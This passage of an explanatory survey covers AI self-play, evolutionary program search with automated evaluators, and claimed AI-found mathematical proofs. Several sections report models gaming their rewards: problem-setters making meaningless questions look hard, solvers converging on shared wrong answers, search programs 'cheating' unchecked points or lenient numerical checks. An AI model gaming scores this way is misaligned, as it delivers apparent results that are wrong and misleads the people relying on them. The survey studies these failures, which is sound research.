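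KataGo had spent almost no computation on the ring positions in training, even though the rules of Go determine the right answer there as fully as in any other position. A perfect verifier therefore doesn't guarantee complete knowledge, because a player can learn only from the situations its training produces.

### Self-play with language models

Language has no natural equivalent of an opponent's move, so researchers use one model to pose problems and another to solve them. Both usually start as the same pretrained model. The systems differ mainly in how they determine which answers are right.

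In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a model sets itself programming problems and a computer checks its work. The model writes small Python programs, then has to predict a program's output, find an input that gives a stated output, or reconstruct a program from examples. The system runs each program twice and rejects it if it crashes or gives two different results. The model earns 1 − s for setting a problem that it solves on a share s of its attempts, but nothing if it always or never solves it. A problem solved once in eight tries therefore earns 0.875.

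The name refers to the practice problems, since the model had already been pretrained on ordinary text and code. A 7-billion-weight Qwen model specialised for programming rose from 23.9% to 39.1% on an average of six mathematics benchmarks after practising only on programs. The ordinary Qwen model of the same size scores 37.0% after its developer's standard fine-tuning, so much of the improvement may be the kind of sharpening that other training also produces. Zhao and colleagues found larger gains in larger models, with overall scores up 5.7 points at 3 billion weights and 13.2 at 14 billion.

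*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also removed the outside check. A "Challenger" writes questions, a "Solver" answers each one many times, and the most common answer counts as correct. Huang and colleagues report that three rounds raised an 8-billion-weight model's average score on general questions by 3.81 points. But the vote can't catch errors that most of the answers share, and these become more common as the questions get harder. *VisPlay* (2025), which uses a similar method for questions about images, estimates that the accuracy of the model's self-made answers fell from 72% to 61% over successive rounds.

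A low success rate does not show that a question is hard, because ambiguous and broken questions also produce wrong answers. A model that writes questions can therefore make them seem difficult by making them meaningless, which a chess player cannot do with a position.

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Survive or Collapse*. They trained a model to predict the output of programs it had written itself. They varied whether a filter like the one in *Absolute Zero* screened the programs, and whether the reward came from the true output or from agreement among the model's own 16 answers. The model began at 14% accuracy. With the filter, it reached 67% to 71% under every reward they tried. Without it, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward, even the one based on the true output, because the training pool filled with programs that had no single right output. Models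 rewarded for agreement learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

Once the filter was on, using the model's majority answer worked almost as well as using the correct answer. This is probably because the model's errors are scattered when a question has one definite answer, so the majority is usually right. If so, self-play is mostly sharpening, which makes the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce.

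Gains from self-play have rarely lasted. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) describes a common pattern in which rapid early progress is followed by collapse, as the problem-setter drifts towards trivial or unsolvable tasks. In *SQL-Zero* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, a 7-billion-weight model scored 57.4%, 58.0% and 58.4% in successive rounds, while a smaller model's score rose and then fell. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) attributes the problem to a loss of variety in the questions, and reports an average gain of 4.4 points with an 8-billion-weight model when the problem-setter was forced to vary them.

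*Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025) reports steady improvement for more than 250 training steps, compared with 45 for the Solver in *R-Zero*. AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps, though the steps are not equivalent. Language-model self-play has so far been too brief, and the problems it generates too repetitive, to show whether its gains could compound as they did in games.

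## Search with automated evaluators

When a language model sets its own problems, it tends to drift towards trivial or broken ones. People can prevent this by choosing the problem themselves and writing a program to score the answers the model proposes. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that takes this approach by pairing a pretrained language model with an automatic evaluator. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, works on the same principle. Both search at inference time, so their discoveries are stored in a file of code rather than in the language model's weights.

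### How the loop works

FunSearch's best-known result is about cap sets. There are 3⁸ = 6,561 lists of eight numbers in which each number is 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of these lists in which no three different lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. Mathematicians want to know how large a cap set can be.

The DeepMind team wrote a short program that goes through the lists and adds each one unless that would break the rule. The result depends heavily on the order, so they left the order to a single function that gives every list a priority. FunSearch improves this function in a loop:

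1. It runs a simple starting function and scores it by the size of the cap set that results.
2. It puts a few of the better functions so far, typically two, into a prompt, and the language model writes a new version.
3. It runs the new version and scores it, or discards it if it crashes or takes too long.
4. It stores the scored version, picks functions for the next prompt from the store, favouring high scores, and returns to step 2.

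Researchers call this evolutionary search because the language model generates variants and their scores determine which ones are kept. FunSearch also keeps several separate populations of programs, called islands. *The Little Scientist* (2026) explains that FunSearch periodically clears out the weakest islands and restocks them from the survivors, which stops one early success from taking over the whole search.

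Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, set out how AlphaEvolve differs:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What the model edits | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Time to score a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors at once |
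| Proposals needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Language model | Small; larger ones didn't help | Benefits from the strongest models |
| Prompt | Earlier solutions only | Earlier solutions with more context and feedback |

A conventional search can test millions of candidates in the time one call to a language model takes. For most problems, Georgiev and colleagues therefore had AlphaEvolve write programs that search for a good answer. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far, and its score is the best answer it finds. Programs that explore widely tend to score best early in a run, while later the best ones tend to make fine adjustments.

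AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, used no language model. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (2022) describes how it searched for ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers, with fewer multiplications. DeepMind turned the task into a one-player game. The rule for multiplying two 2×2 matrices can be written as a 4×4×4 block of numbers, eight of them 1 and the rest 0. Each move subtracts a block built from three short lists of numbers, and the player has to reach all zeros. A finished game gives a correct algorithm with one multiplication per move. The schoolbook method takes eight moves, and the method Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes seven.

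AlphaTensor learned this game using AlphaZero's method, with extra practice on puzzles that DeepMind generated. Its knowledge therefore came from the rules and from practice, while FunSearch relies on what its language model learned from human code.

### Why a graded score matters

Suppose an improvement needs three changes to a program, and the language model makes each change in 1% of its proposals. If the score rises only for the complete improvement, one proposal has to contain all three changes, which happens with probability 0.01³ = 10⁻⁶. By the pass@k formula, reaching a 95% chance of success takes ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 10⁻⁶) proposals, or about 3 million.

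If each of the three changes raises the score by itself, the search can find them one at a time, as in the earlier ten-step example, and needs about 300 proposals on average. If the first change raises the score by itself but the other two raise it only together, the average is 10,100 proposals, 100 for the first change and 10,000 for the other two.

| What raises the score | Average number of proposals | Proposals for a 95% chance |
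|---|---|---|
| Only all three changes together | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| The first change, then the other two together | 10,100 | 30,000 |
| Each change separately | 300 | 630 |

If each of k steps has probability p per proposal, completing them all takes about k/p proposals with a graded score and 1/pᵏ without one. An AlphaEvolve run of 5,000 proposals would have a 0.5% chance of making the three-part jump, but would almost certainly complete three separately scored steps, so the design of the score often matters more than the number of proposals.

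Georgiev and colleagues searched for arrangements of cylinders that all touch one another. Scoring an arrangement by the distances between the cylinders worked better and faster than counting how many touched. A count gives two cylinders that almost touch the same score as two that are far apart.

A mathematical proof seems to allow only a pass or a fail, but some proofs can have a graded score too. Li, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement*, illustrate this with Archimedes' method of approximating π by polygons. One can prove that the error for a polygon with 2ⁿ⁺² sides is less than κ/4ⁿ, where κ = 4/c and c comes from a lemma of the form

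sin x > x − x³/c.

With c = 4 the proof gives κ = 1. Replacing this lemma with the sharper one for c = 6 lowers κ to 2/3 without changing the rest of the proof. Li, Saha and colleagues write a longer proof as a "blueprint" of such lemmas. AI agents then improve one lemma at a time, while software checks the logic and the numbers.

The arithmetic assumes that every step towards the improvement raises the score. If the first change makes a program worse until the second is made, selection will usually discard the first. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve does well when the score rises smoothly towards a good answer and sometimes struggles when it doesn't.

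### What these searches have found

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions, beating the previous record of 496. AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, in arithmetic where the only numbers are 0 and 1, compared with 49 for Strassen's method applied twice. For 5×5 matrices in the same arithmetic, AlphaTensor needed only 96 multiplications, but within days the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer, working without a neural network of their own, found a method that needs 95. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement on Strassen's method for that case in 56 years.

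The May 2025 paper that introduced AlphaEvolve tested it on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. In November 2025 Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, published a larger study of 67 problems. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known answer in most cases, improved on it in several, and fell short of published results in others. Preparing a problem took at most a few hours on average. Georgiev and colleagues say that experts using traditional methods could probably have matched some of the improvements, and that AlphaEvolve's advantage is that it can take on many problems with little supervision.

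One improvement concerns Kakeya sets, which are sets of points that contain a line in every direction. In three dimensions, with arithmetic modulo a prime p that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a set with

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. At p = 101 that is 266,501 of the 1,030,301 points in the space. The first two terms match the earlier record, so the gain is confined to a much smaller remainder. Other DeepMind systems then proved the formula and checked the proof formally.

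Several groups have reported further records from similar searches. Guo, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *EPOCH*, claim a procedure that finds the middle value of 23 numbers in 54 comparisons, and 11 improved bounds on border rank, a measure of how many multiplications an approximate algorithm needs. They also report a quantum circuit for the AES encryption standard with 14.1% fewer resource-intensive "T gates" than the optimisation program PyZX achieved. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) uses an open version of AlphaEvolve to study how many ones fit in a grid of zeros and ones without forming a forbidden block. *ImprovEvolve* (2026) combines a language model with basin-hopping, a classical technique that repeatedly jumps away from a good solution, then improves the new one step by step. After light human adjustments, its solutions match or exceed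 those of specialised global solvers.

Li, Saha and colleagues used agents to work on two constants whose exact values are unknown. For Grothendieck's constant, which matters in optimisation and quantum information, they gave the first explicit improvement on a 1977 bound, lowering it by only 10⁻¹⁷. For Korenblum's constant, from complex analysis, they raised the lower bound from 0.3554 to 0.356565. Frank Wikström has since raised it to 0.4263 by a different method, a gain about 60 times as large. The agents were tightening an existing argument, which may never get close to the true value however much it is tightened.

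### Searches that stalled and scores that misled

Li, Saha and colleagues also tried a standard evolutionary search on Korenblum's constant. They used ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 proposing the programs, and ran it for 100 generations on four islands. Of the 103 programs it evaluated, 88 passed the checks at the starting value of 0.3554, 15 failed, and none improved the bound. The language model kept making cosmetic edits to the starting proof without changing its structure.

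The score in this search was graded, so any higher bound would have counted as progress, but no proposal raised it. In the arithmetic above, p was close to zero for every step the model tended to propose. The run was also short. Even if 1% of proposals improved the bound, a run of 103 would contain no improvement about 36% of the time. Li, Saha and colleagues gave the model no tools and did not match the budget to that of their own system, so the failure is stronger evidence about this set-up than about evolutionary search in general.

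Other searches raise the score without solving the problem, which Georgiev and colleagues call "cheating". Some of their problems require a function that is never negative, but a computer can check it only at a finite number of points, so a program can earn a high score with a function that dips below zero between them. Other programs exploited errors made by cheap language models that were part of the problem set-up. In some problems the search also drifted towards stable but trivial solutions until the mathematicians redesigned the score.

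Li, Saha and colleagues found a flaw of this kind in their own work on Grothendieck's constant. Their bound depends on an intermediate number that should be as small as possible. On 30 April 2026 their agents reduced it from about 8 × 10¹⁴ to 1/268,000 in roughly 11 hours. Three days later an audit showed that some of the numerical checks had cut a calculation short and only roughly estimated the resulting error. With rigorous checks, the best value they could certify was 2/7, about 77,000 times the earlier result. Most of the original reduction survived because the starting value was so large, but over the last stretch the agents had been refining their numbers against a check that was too lenient.

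A high score can also fail to carry over to new cases. On the 12 programming tasks that Guo, Mo and colleagues used during development, their system scored 0.65 and the strongest competitor 0.53, a lead of 0.12. On unseen inputs for seven test tasks, its lead over that competitor was only 0.04, although the two leads come from different sets of tasks.

### Dividing the credit

If the language model already knew most of a discovery, the search was a form of elicitation. One way to estimate the model's contribution is to run the same loop with a different model or with none.

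*EvoMO-SR* (2026) reports an experiment of the second kind. The system looks for formulas that fit data from simulated oscillators, and its language model edits the current formula at each step. The experimenters replaced these edits with a standard random operator, which swaps part of a formula for a randomly generated part. Over five runs on each of two datasets, the language model's formulas were more accurate. Both versions used the same evaluator, so the difference came from the proposer.

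For the first kind, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, ran 15 language models in the same fixed search loop on eight tasks, including route planning, packing and equation discovery. They ran each model twice on each task from the same starting population, with 30 generations of ten proposals per run, for a total of 72,000 proposals. They also measured how well each model did without search by taking the best of 12 direct answers.

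Models that did better without search usually did better with it, but the relationship was loose. On a route-planning problem with 60 cities, Gemini-1.5-Pro and Mistral-7B-Instruct started at about the same level. Gemini kept improving and concentrated on one region of good solutions, while Mistral proposed novel routes that brought no improvement. A statistical model using ability without search and the size of each edit explained 20% of the variation in final results. Adding the share of proposals that improved on the programs in the prompt raised this to 37%. Runs that improve often tend to finish higher, however, so this share is close to the outcome itself and is less useful for explaining what makes a model good at proposing programs.

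Georgiev and colleagues compared an expensive model with one whose output cost about a thirtieth as much. On a simple problem, the cheaper model needed about twice as many calls but beat the published bound for a few dollars in total. On a harder problem, it never found the most elaborate constructions. They also noticed that runs with only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in cheaper ones, perhaps because the cheap models added variety. In contrast, when Zhang, Chen and colleagues replaced part of a good proposer's output with a weaker refiner's, performance fell on all three tasks, though less consistently on one. Their experiment was more controlled, but they deliberately chose replacements that were poor at refining solutions, so a different kind of cheap model might still help.

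The evolutionary loop may contribute less than is usually assumed. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compares purpose-built evolutionary systems with two simpler methods that have the same budget. One asks the model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The other shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, so scores affect only the final choice. In every setting, at least one of the simple methods matched or beat an evolutionary system. On those problems, most of the performance seems to have come from the model that proposed the programs, with a scorer to pick the best one.

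*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) disputes how far this holds, noting that the simple methods did not consistently beat both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve in any domain and did worse in the three domains it examines. Part of the disagreement is about budgets. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared three search strategies on five common tasks, varying the number of separate starts and the number of steps from each. The ranking changed with the budget, and on one task the strategy that ranked last with one start ranked first with 40. Many published comparisons also lack a basic control. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 systems for recommendation and ranking, none of which had been compared with a random search of equal budget.

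Some controlled comparisons do favour feedback. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) tests programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among users. Every method used the same language model and made 64 proposals in each of ten runs. Prompting without feedback improved little after the first few proposals, while the evolutionary methods kept improving.

Li, Saha and colleagues separated the parts of their system more finely. They restarted both of their problems from an intermediate point and gave each version at least as much time and computation as the full system had used:

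| Version | Grothendieck: intermediate number, starting at 1 (lower is better) | Korenblum: lower bound, starting at 0.35646 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system, with planning, writing and checking agents that can use tools | 0.0000025 | 0.35658 |
| One model without tools, with feedback after each attempt | 0.004 | 0.35648 |
| Independent attempts, keeping the best | 0.071 | No improvement |
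| Full system without the blueprint | No improvement | No improvement |

On the Grothendieck problem, four of the six independent attempts passed the checks. All four used the same idea and scored between 0.07 and 0.10, so even many more attempts would probably have repeated it. The model with feedback went beyond that idea, and the full system went much further because its agents could run and repair their code before submitting it. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gaps on this problem are very large.

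The last row of the table shows how much the results depended on people. Without the researchers' hand-built blueprint, the agents wrote 5,646 lines of formal proof on the Korenblum problem but made no improvement. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* also finds that the search space, which people usually choose, limits how good the results can be. When researchers changed the space, both simple and complex methods found better bounds.

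Telling an automated search what result is possible can improve what it finds. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for Nikodym sets, relatives of Kakeya sets, in a plane with q² points. Without help it found sets of size q² − O(q log q). When they told it that q² − q^(3/2) + O(q log q) was possible, without saying how, it immediately found much smaller sets and eventually reached that size. For q = 10,201, ignoring the constants, the hint raised the number of points left out of the set from about 94,000 to about a million. They report that experts in a problem's field always got much better results from AlphaEvolve than other users.

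By a rough information-theoretic estimate, the evaluator contributes little directly. Selecting an output that the model produces once in a million attempts takes about 20 bits. A graded score can supply them in three steps of about 6.6 bits, which takes far fewer attempts. A long run might keep 100 improvements, each of which the model makes once in 50 tries, for a total of about 560 bits. But specifying the earlier 200-token proof from scratch would take about 3,100 bits, since random tokens would produce it with a probability of 10⁻⁹⁴⁰, and AlphaEvolve's programs are often far longer. The language model supplies the rest. Most of that is ordinary knowledge of how to write working code, though, and the evaluator's few hundred bits may be exactly the ones that separate a new result from an old one, so counting bits can't settle whether the discovery came from the model or the evaluator.

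Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions that were within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had found, because finding the right combination of standard ideas took too much time and effort. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights. This makes sense, because a graded score can guide a search through many small steps but cannot help when the solution requires a single jump that the proposer almost never makes.

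Even when the steps are small, it can be hard to tell whether the search found them or the model recalled them from its training data. AlphaEvolve's four-dimensional Kakeya construction matched one already in the literature, up to a change of variables, except on a three-dimensional part of the space. Nobody had given AlphaEvolve the earlier paper, but the language model may have seen it in pretraining. Rerunning the search with a model whose training data ended before that paper appeared would help show whether the search could find the construction without it.

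## New mathematical results from general-purpose models and where they came from

The origin of AlphaEvolve's Kakeya construction is uncertain. General-purpose models have since produced hundreds of other results of uncertain origin, mostly as written proofs, without anyone having to build a separate evaluator for each problem. Such a proof may repeat a published answer, combine known steps in a new way, or depend on a new idea. The last two both count as superhuman knowledge in the sense used here, and they are hard to tell apart. In 2025 OpenAI even mistook published answers for new ones.

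### Ten answers that were already in print

Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that collects the more than a thousand problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős and marks each one open or solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that the company's GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to *AI and Math State of the Art*, GPT-5 had found ten existing papers and had proved nothing new. Bloom had marked the problems open because he did not know of those papers.

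Finding the papers was useful, but the episode shows that listing a problem as "open" is weak evidence that a model's solution is new. The label means only that the list's maintainer knows of no solution, and a model may have seen one in pretraining. If GPT-5 had written out the ten proofs from memory without naming the papers, the mistake would have been much harder to spot.

### Proofs that mathematicians accept as new

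By January 2026, several Erdős problems had moved from open to solved within a few weeks, and Storyboard18's *OpenAI's latest model shows breakthroughs in solving longstanding math problems* reports that many of the solutions were credited to AI systems. Terence Tao keeps a public record of such contributions. He separates AI proofs with no known earlier source from those whose answer later turned up in print, and both from cases in which a model only searched the literature or translated a known proof into a computer-checkable form.

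Other mathematicians grade a result by its significance and by how much of the work the model did alone. In *Bolzano*, Balko, Grebík and colleagues (2026) did this for eight problems that they gave to a system in which several language models write proofs and another checks them. They rate six of the results as publishable research and five as essentially autonomous. One of those five, in game theory, came only after a researcher pointed out the direction of the proof. On a problem in complexity theory, the system's first proof had flaws, and it succeeded after a researcher told it to try a different approach. Balko and colleagues admit that human and AI contributions are hard to separate, since even choosing the right problem takes human judgement.

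Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, say that many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. They make an exception for three famous problems, including the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's conjecture about it.

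That proof is 18 pages long. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a version in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof, takes 1.2 million lines. Most of the extra length comes from a deep theorem that the written proof only cites. So at least one major ingredient was already in the literature, and the new part was how the model used it.

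Mathematicians can also rule out recall by testing models on problems whose solutions have never been online. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes First Proof, in which mathematicians contribute research problems they have solved but not posted anywhere. In the second batch, referees passed at least one AI solution on seven of the ten problems, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. But the contributors chose problems with short proofs, so success may have needed only a good command of standard techniques.

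### Sixty-eight problems on a fixed budget

Most reports of solved problems leave out the failures. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried to fix this with FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom chose them for interest and difficulty, and included only conjectures whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. It gets one attempt, limited to $300 of computation and 72 hours. It has no internet access, but can use an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

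Epoch tested five models. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none. Astra's success rate was therefore 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4% to 10%.

Adamczewski and Bloom also made further attempts with Astra, many with larger budgets. Across all attempts it solved five conjectures:

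| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Infinite graphs that are almost two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Primes that divide the sums of pairs of numbers | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Trees inside graphs with many edges | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
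| 571 | Growth rates for graphs that avoid a pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Finding the five solutions cost over $220,000 in computation, or about $44,000 each. The 14 successful attempts cost a total of about $4,600, so roughly 98% of the money went on failed attempts. At least 172 of those failed attempts were on the other 63 conjectures.

Adamczewski and Bloom put the official run at roughly $20,000, the cost of 68 attempts at $300 each. But OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software calculated its costs at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates. Attempts that hit the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572, which puts the whole run at about $37,000. Epoch later recalculated the costs and dropped the solution to problem 1 from the official score because it had cost $405. The correction was fair to the other models, although Astra might have worked differently if it had been given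 its true remaining budget.

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt, always for less than $300, while four other models failed on both. Its repeated success shows that those solutions were not luck. It found three distinct arguments for each problem, which counts against the idea that it was reproducing a single forgotten paper. The failures on other problems are less informative, because a model that fails a problem three times could still have up to a 63% chance of success on each attempt.

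The proof of problem 548 shows how familiar the ingredients of a new result can be. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by edges, and a tree is a connected graph with no closed loops. Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured in 1962 that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree on k points, provided n is at least k. Take a graph with n points and m edges, put the points in some order, and pick a later point that shares an edge with the first. There are exactly 2m(n − 1)! ways to do this. An inductive argument shows that if the graph lacks some tree on k points, the number of ways cannot exceed (k − 2)n!. So

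2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!,

which gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. A graph with more edges than that must contain the tree.

Counting over all orderings is an old technique, but graph theorists had worked on this conjecture for more than sixty years without finding the right thing to count. Whether the proof is a recombination or a new idea seems partly a matter of taste. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed, and that experts need time to judge. They consider the proof of problem 571 the hardest of the five, and its relation to earlier work on the problem is still unclear.

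### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it can when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that most people who refer to the problem mean the version without such a force, which remains open, and that OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize.

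About 10,000 agents running an unreleased model found the proof in 88 hours. OpenAI says it put its earlier solution for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, into the agents' prompts. It encouraged groups of agents to try different approaches, then used its Codex tool to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof had received such a prompt. OpenAI also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model partway through. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check the Lean version.

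The Navier–Stokes part of the effort used about 130 billion output tokens. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) cites an estimate that a customer would have paid about $22 million for it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a guess of about $1 million for OpenAI's own costs. OpenAI has confirmed neither figure.

The ideas may have come partly from other people. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, posted a proof for the Euler equations the day before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI heard of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI denies this and says its model solved the Euler problem by totally different means, but Scientific American reports that OpenAI's full Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's. Even if no private information reached OpenAI, the model could have learned much of the approach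 from published work on singularities in fluids.

The Lean check gives good reason to believe that the formal theorem is true, provided that its statement matches the real problem. It is weaker evidence for the written paper. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares the paper with the Lean code and finds that the code often assumes stronger bounds than the corresponding results in the paper, so the paper claims more than the code proves. One example is an estimate in Lemma 8.6. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led the work, thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, readers who study the paper to trace the idea's origin may be studying the wrong proof.

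### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the claimed results, including proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science and of a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis.

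OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts for errors within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error in a proof and adds that OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts. About 42% of the main results have Lean versions. If each family has one main result, more than 200 main results have no formal check.

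Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop", while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at cited other mathematicians better. Some mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI thought of the more specialised questions and suspect that the model posed them itself. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this.

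Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counts 17 of its 68 problems as solved by 29 October, up from Astra's five, and credits the release of the manuscripts with solving many of them at once. No model that Epoch has tested has a published training cutoff later than June 2026, which was before any of these solutions appeared. Later models may well have been trained on them.

On 26 October, OpenAI published two more claimed results. One is a proof that implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, which is related to the problem AlphaEvolve worked on. The other is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard certain computing problems are. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026) reports that OpenAI had each proof formalised in Lean the day after the models generated it, though independent experts still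 have to review both. OpenAI is withholding a third proof, of 1,147 pages, about the existence of the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics, until a committee of five physicists is convinced that it is correct.

### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems before the October release, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Most results came from one fixed procedure and used an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time. OpenAI also published abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families.

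The 372 families are about 9% of the 4,000 problems, but this is a rough success rate because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant and a family may cover more than one problem. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, the total time, including failures, was about 32 hours per family. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

Much less is public about training. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI said in September that an internal model had resolved more than 100 open problems in less than a month of training. OpenAI didn't say in that statement whether the training was pretraining, reinforcement learning or both. The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted had urged companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computation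 used. OpenAI gave estimates of the computation but has not named the model or published the prompts.

### Why outsiders cannot trace a result

A finished proof usually doesn't show how the model found it. Mathematicians often describe their false starts, but Tao notes that AI tools are opaque about theirs, especially when the model is a company secret. In July 2026 Alpöge posted an explicit formula for a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known claim in algebra, and said that Claude Fable 5 had discovered it. Anyone can check the formula, but it doesn't show whether the model recalled a similar construction, reasoned its way to this one or tried thousands of others.

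Comparing models gives a little evidence about where a result came from. After OpenAI announced ten results from Astra in August, Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quoted a report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable had since proved one of them in their ordinary chat interfaces. Earlier models could therefore probably have proved at least that result if someone had asked. But anyone who asks after an announcement knows that a solution exists and which problem deserves the effort. If the model can search the web, it may also find the solution.

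OpenAI's model was newer and further trained than the public ones, and it ran with large amounts of computation, so even a clear difference between models cannot be attributed to one cause. The Navier–Stokes run could have used up to 880,000 agent-hours, if all 10,000 agents worked throughout. The October results averaged three hours each, which suggests that a long search was not always necessary. However, this does not show how much pretraining and reinforcement learning each contributed, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many attempts ChatGPT Pro runs in parallel during an hour.

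A company could separate the causes by changing one at a time:

| Comparison on the same problems | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Base model with many attempts and a proof checker | Which results were already within reach after pretraining |
| Saved versions from successive stages of reinforcement learning, with equal budgets | Which results that training brought within reach |
| Final model with one short attempt, then with the full run | How much the search contributed |
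| Model trained without the most relevant papers | How far the result depended on them |

These comparisons would also need the prompts, the failed attempts and a record of any human steering. The base-model test would take about 90,000 hours of computation per problem, at three hours for each of the roughly 30,000 failed attempts calculated earlier, so a company could run it only for a few well-chosen results.

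Even with complete data, the credit each stage gets would depend on the order in which the stages are counted. Suppose a base model proves a theorem once in a million attempts, reinforcement learning raises this to one in 100, and a search makes 1,000 attempts with a reliable checker. The base model with search succeeds 0.1% of the time, the trained model without search 1%, and the trained model with search almost always. Counting search first credits it with 0.1 percentage points and training with nearly 100, while counting training first credits it with one point and search with about 99.

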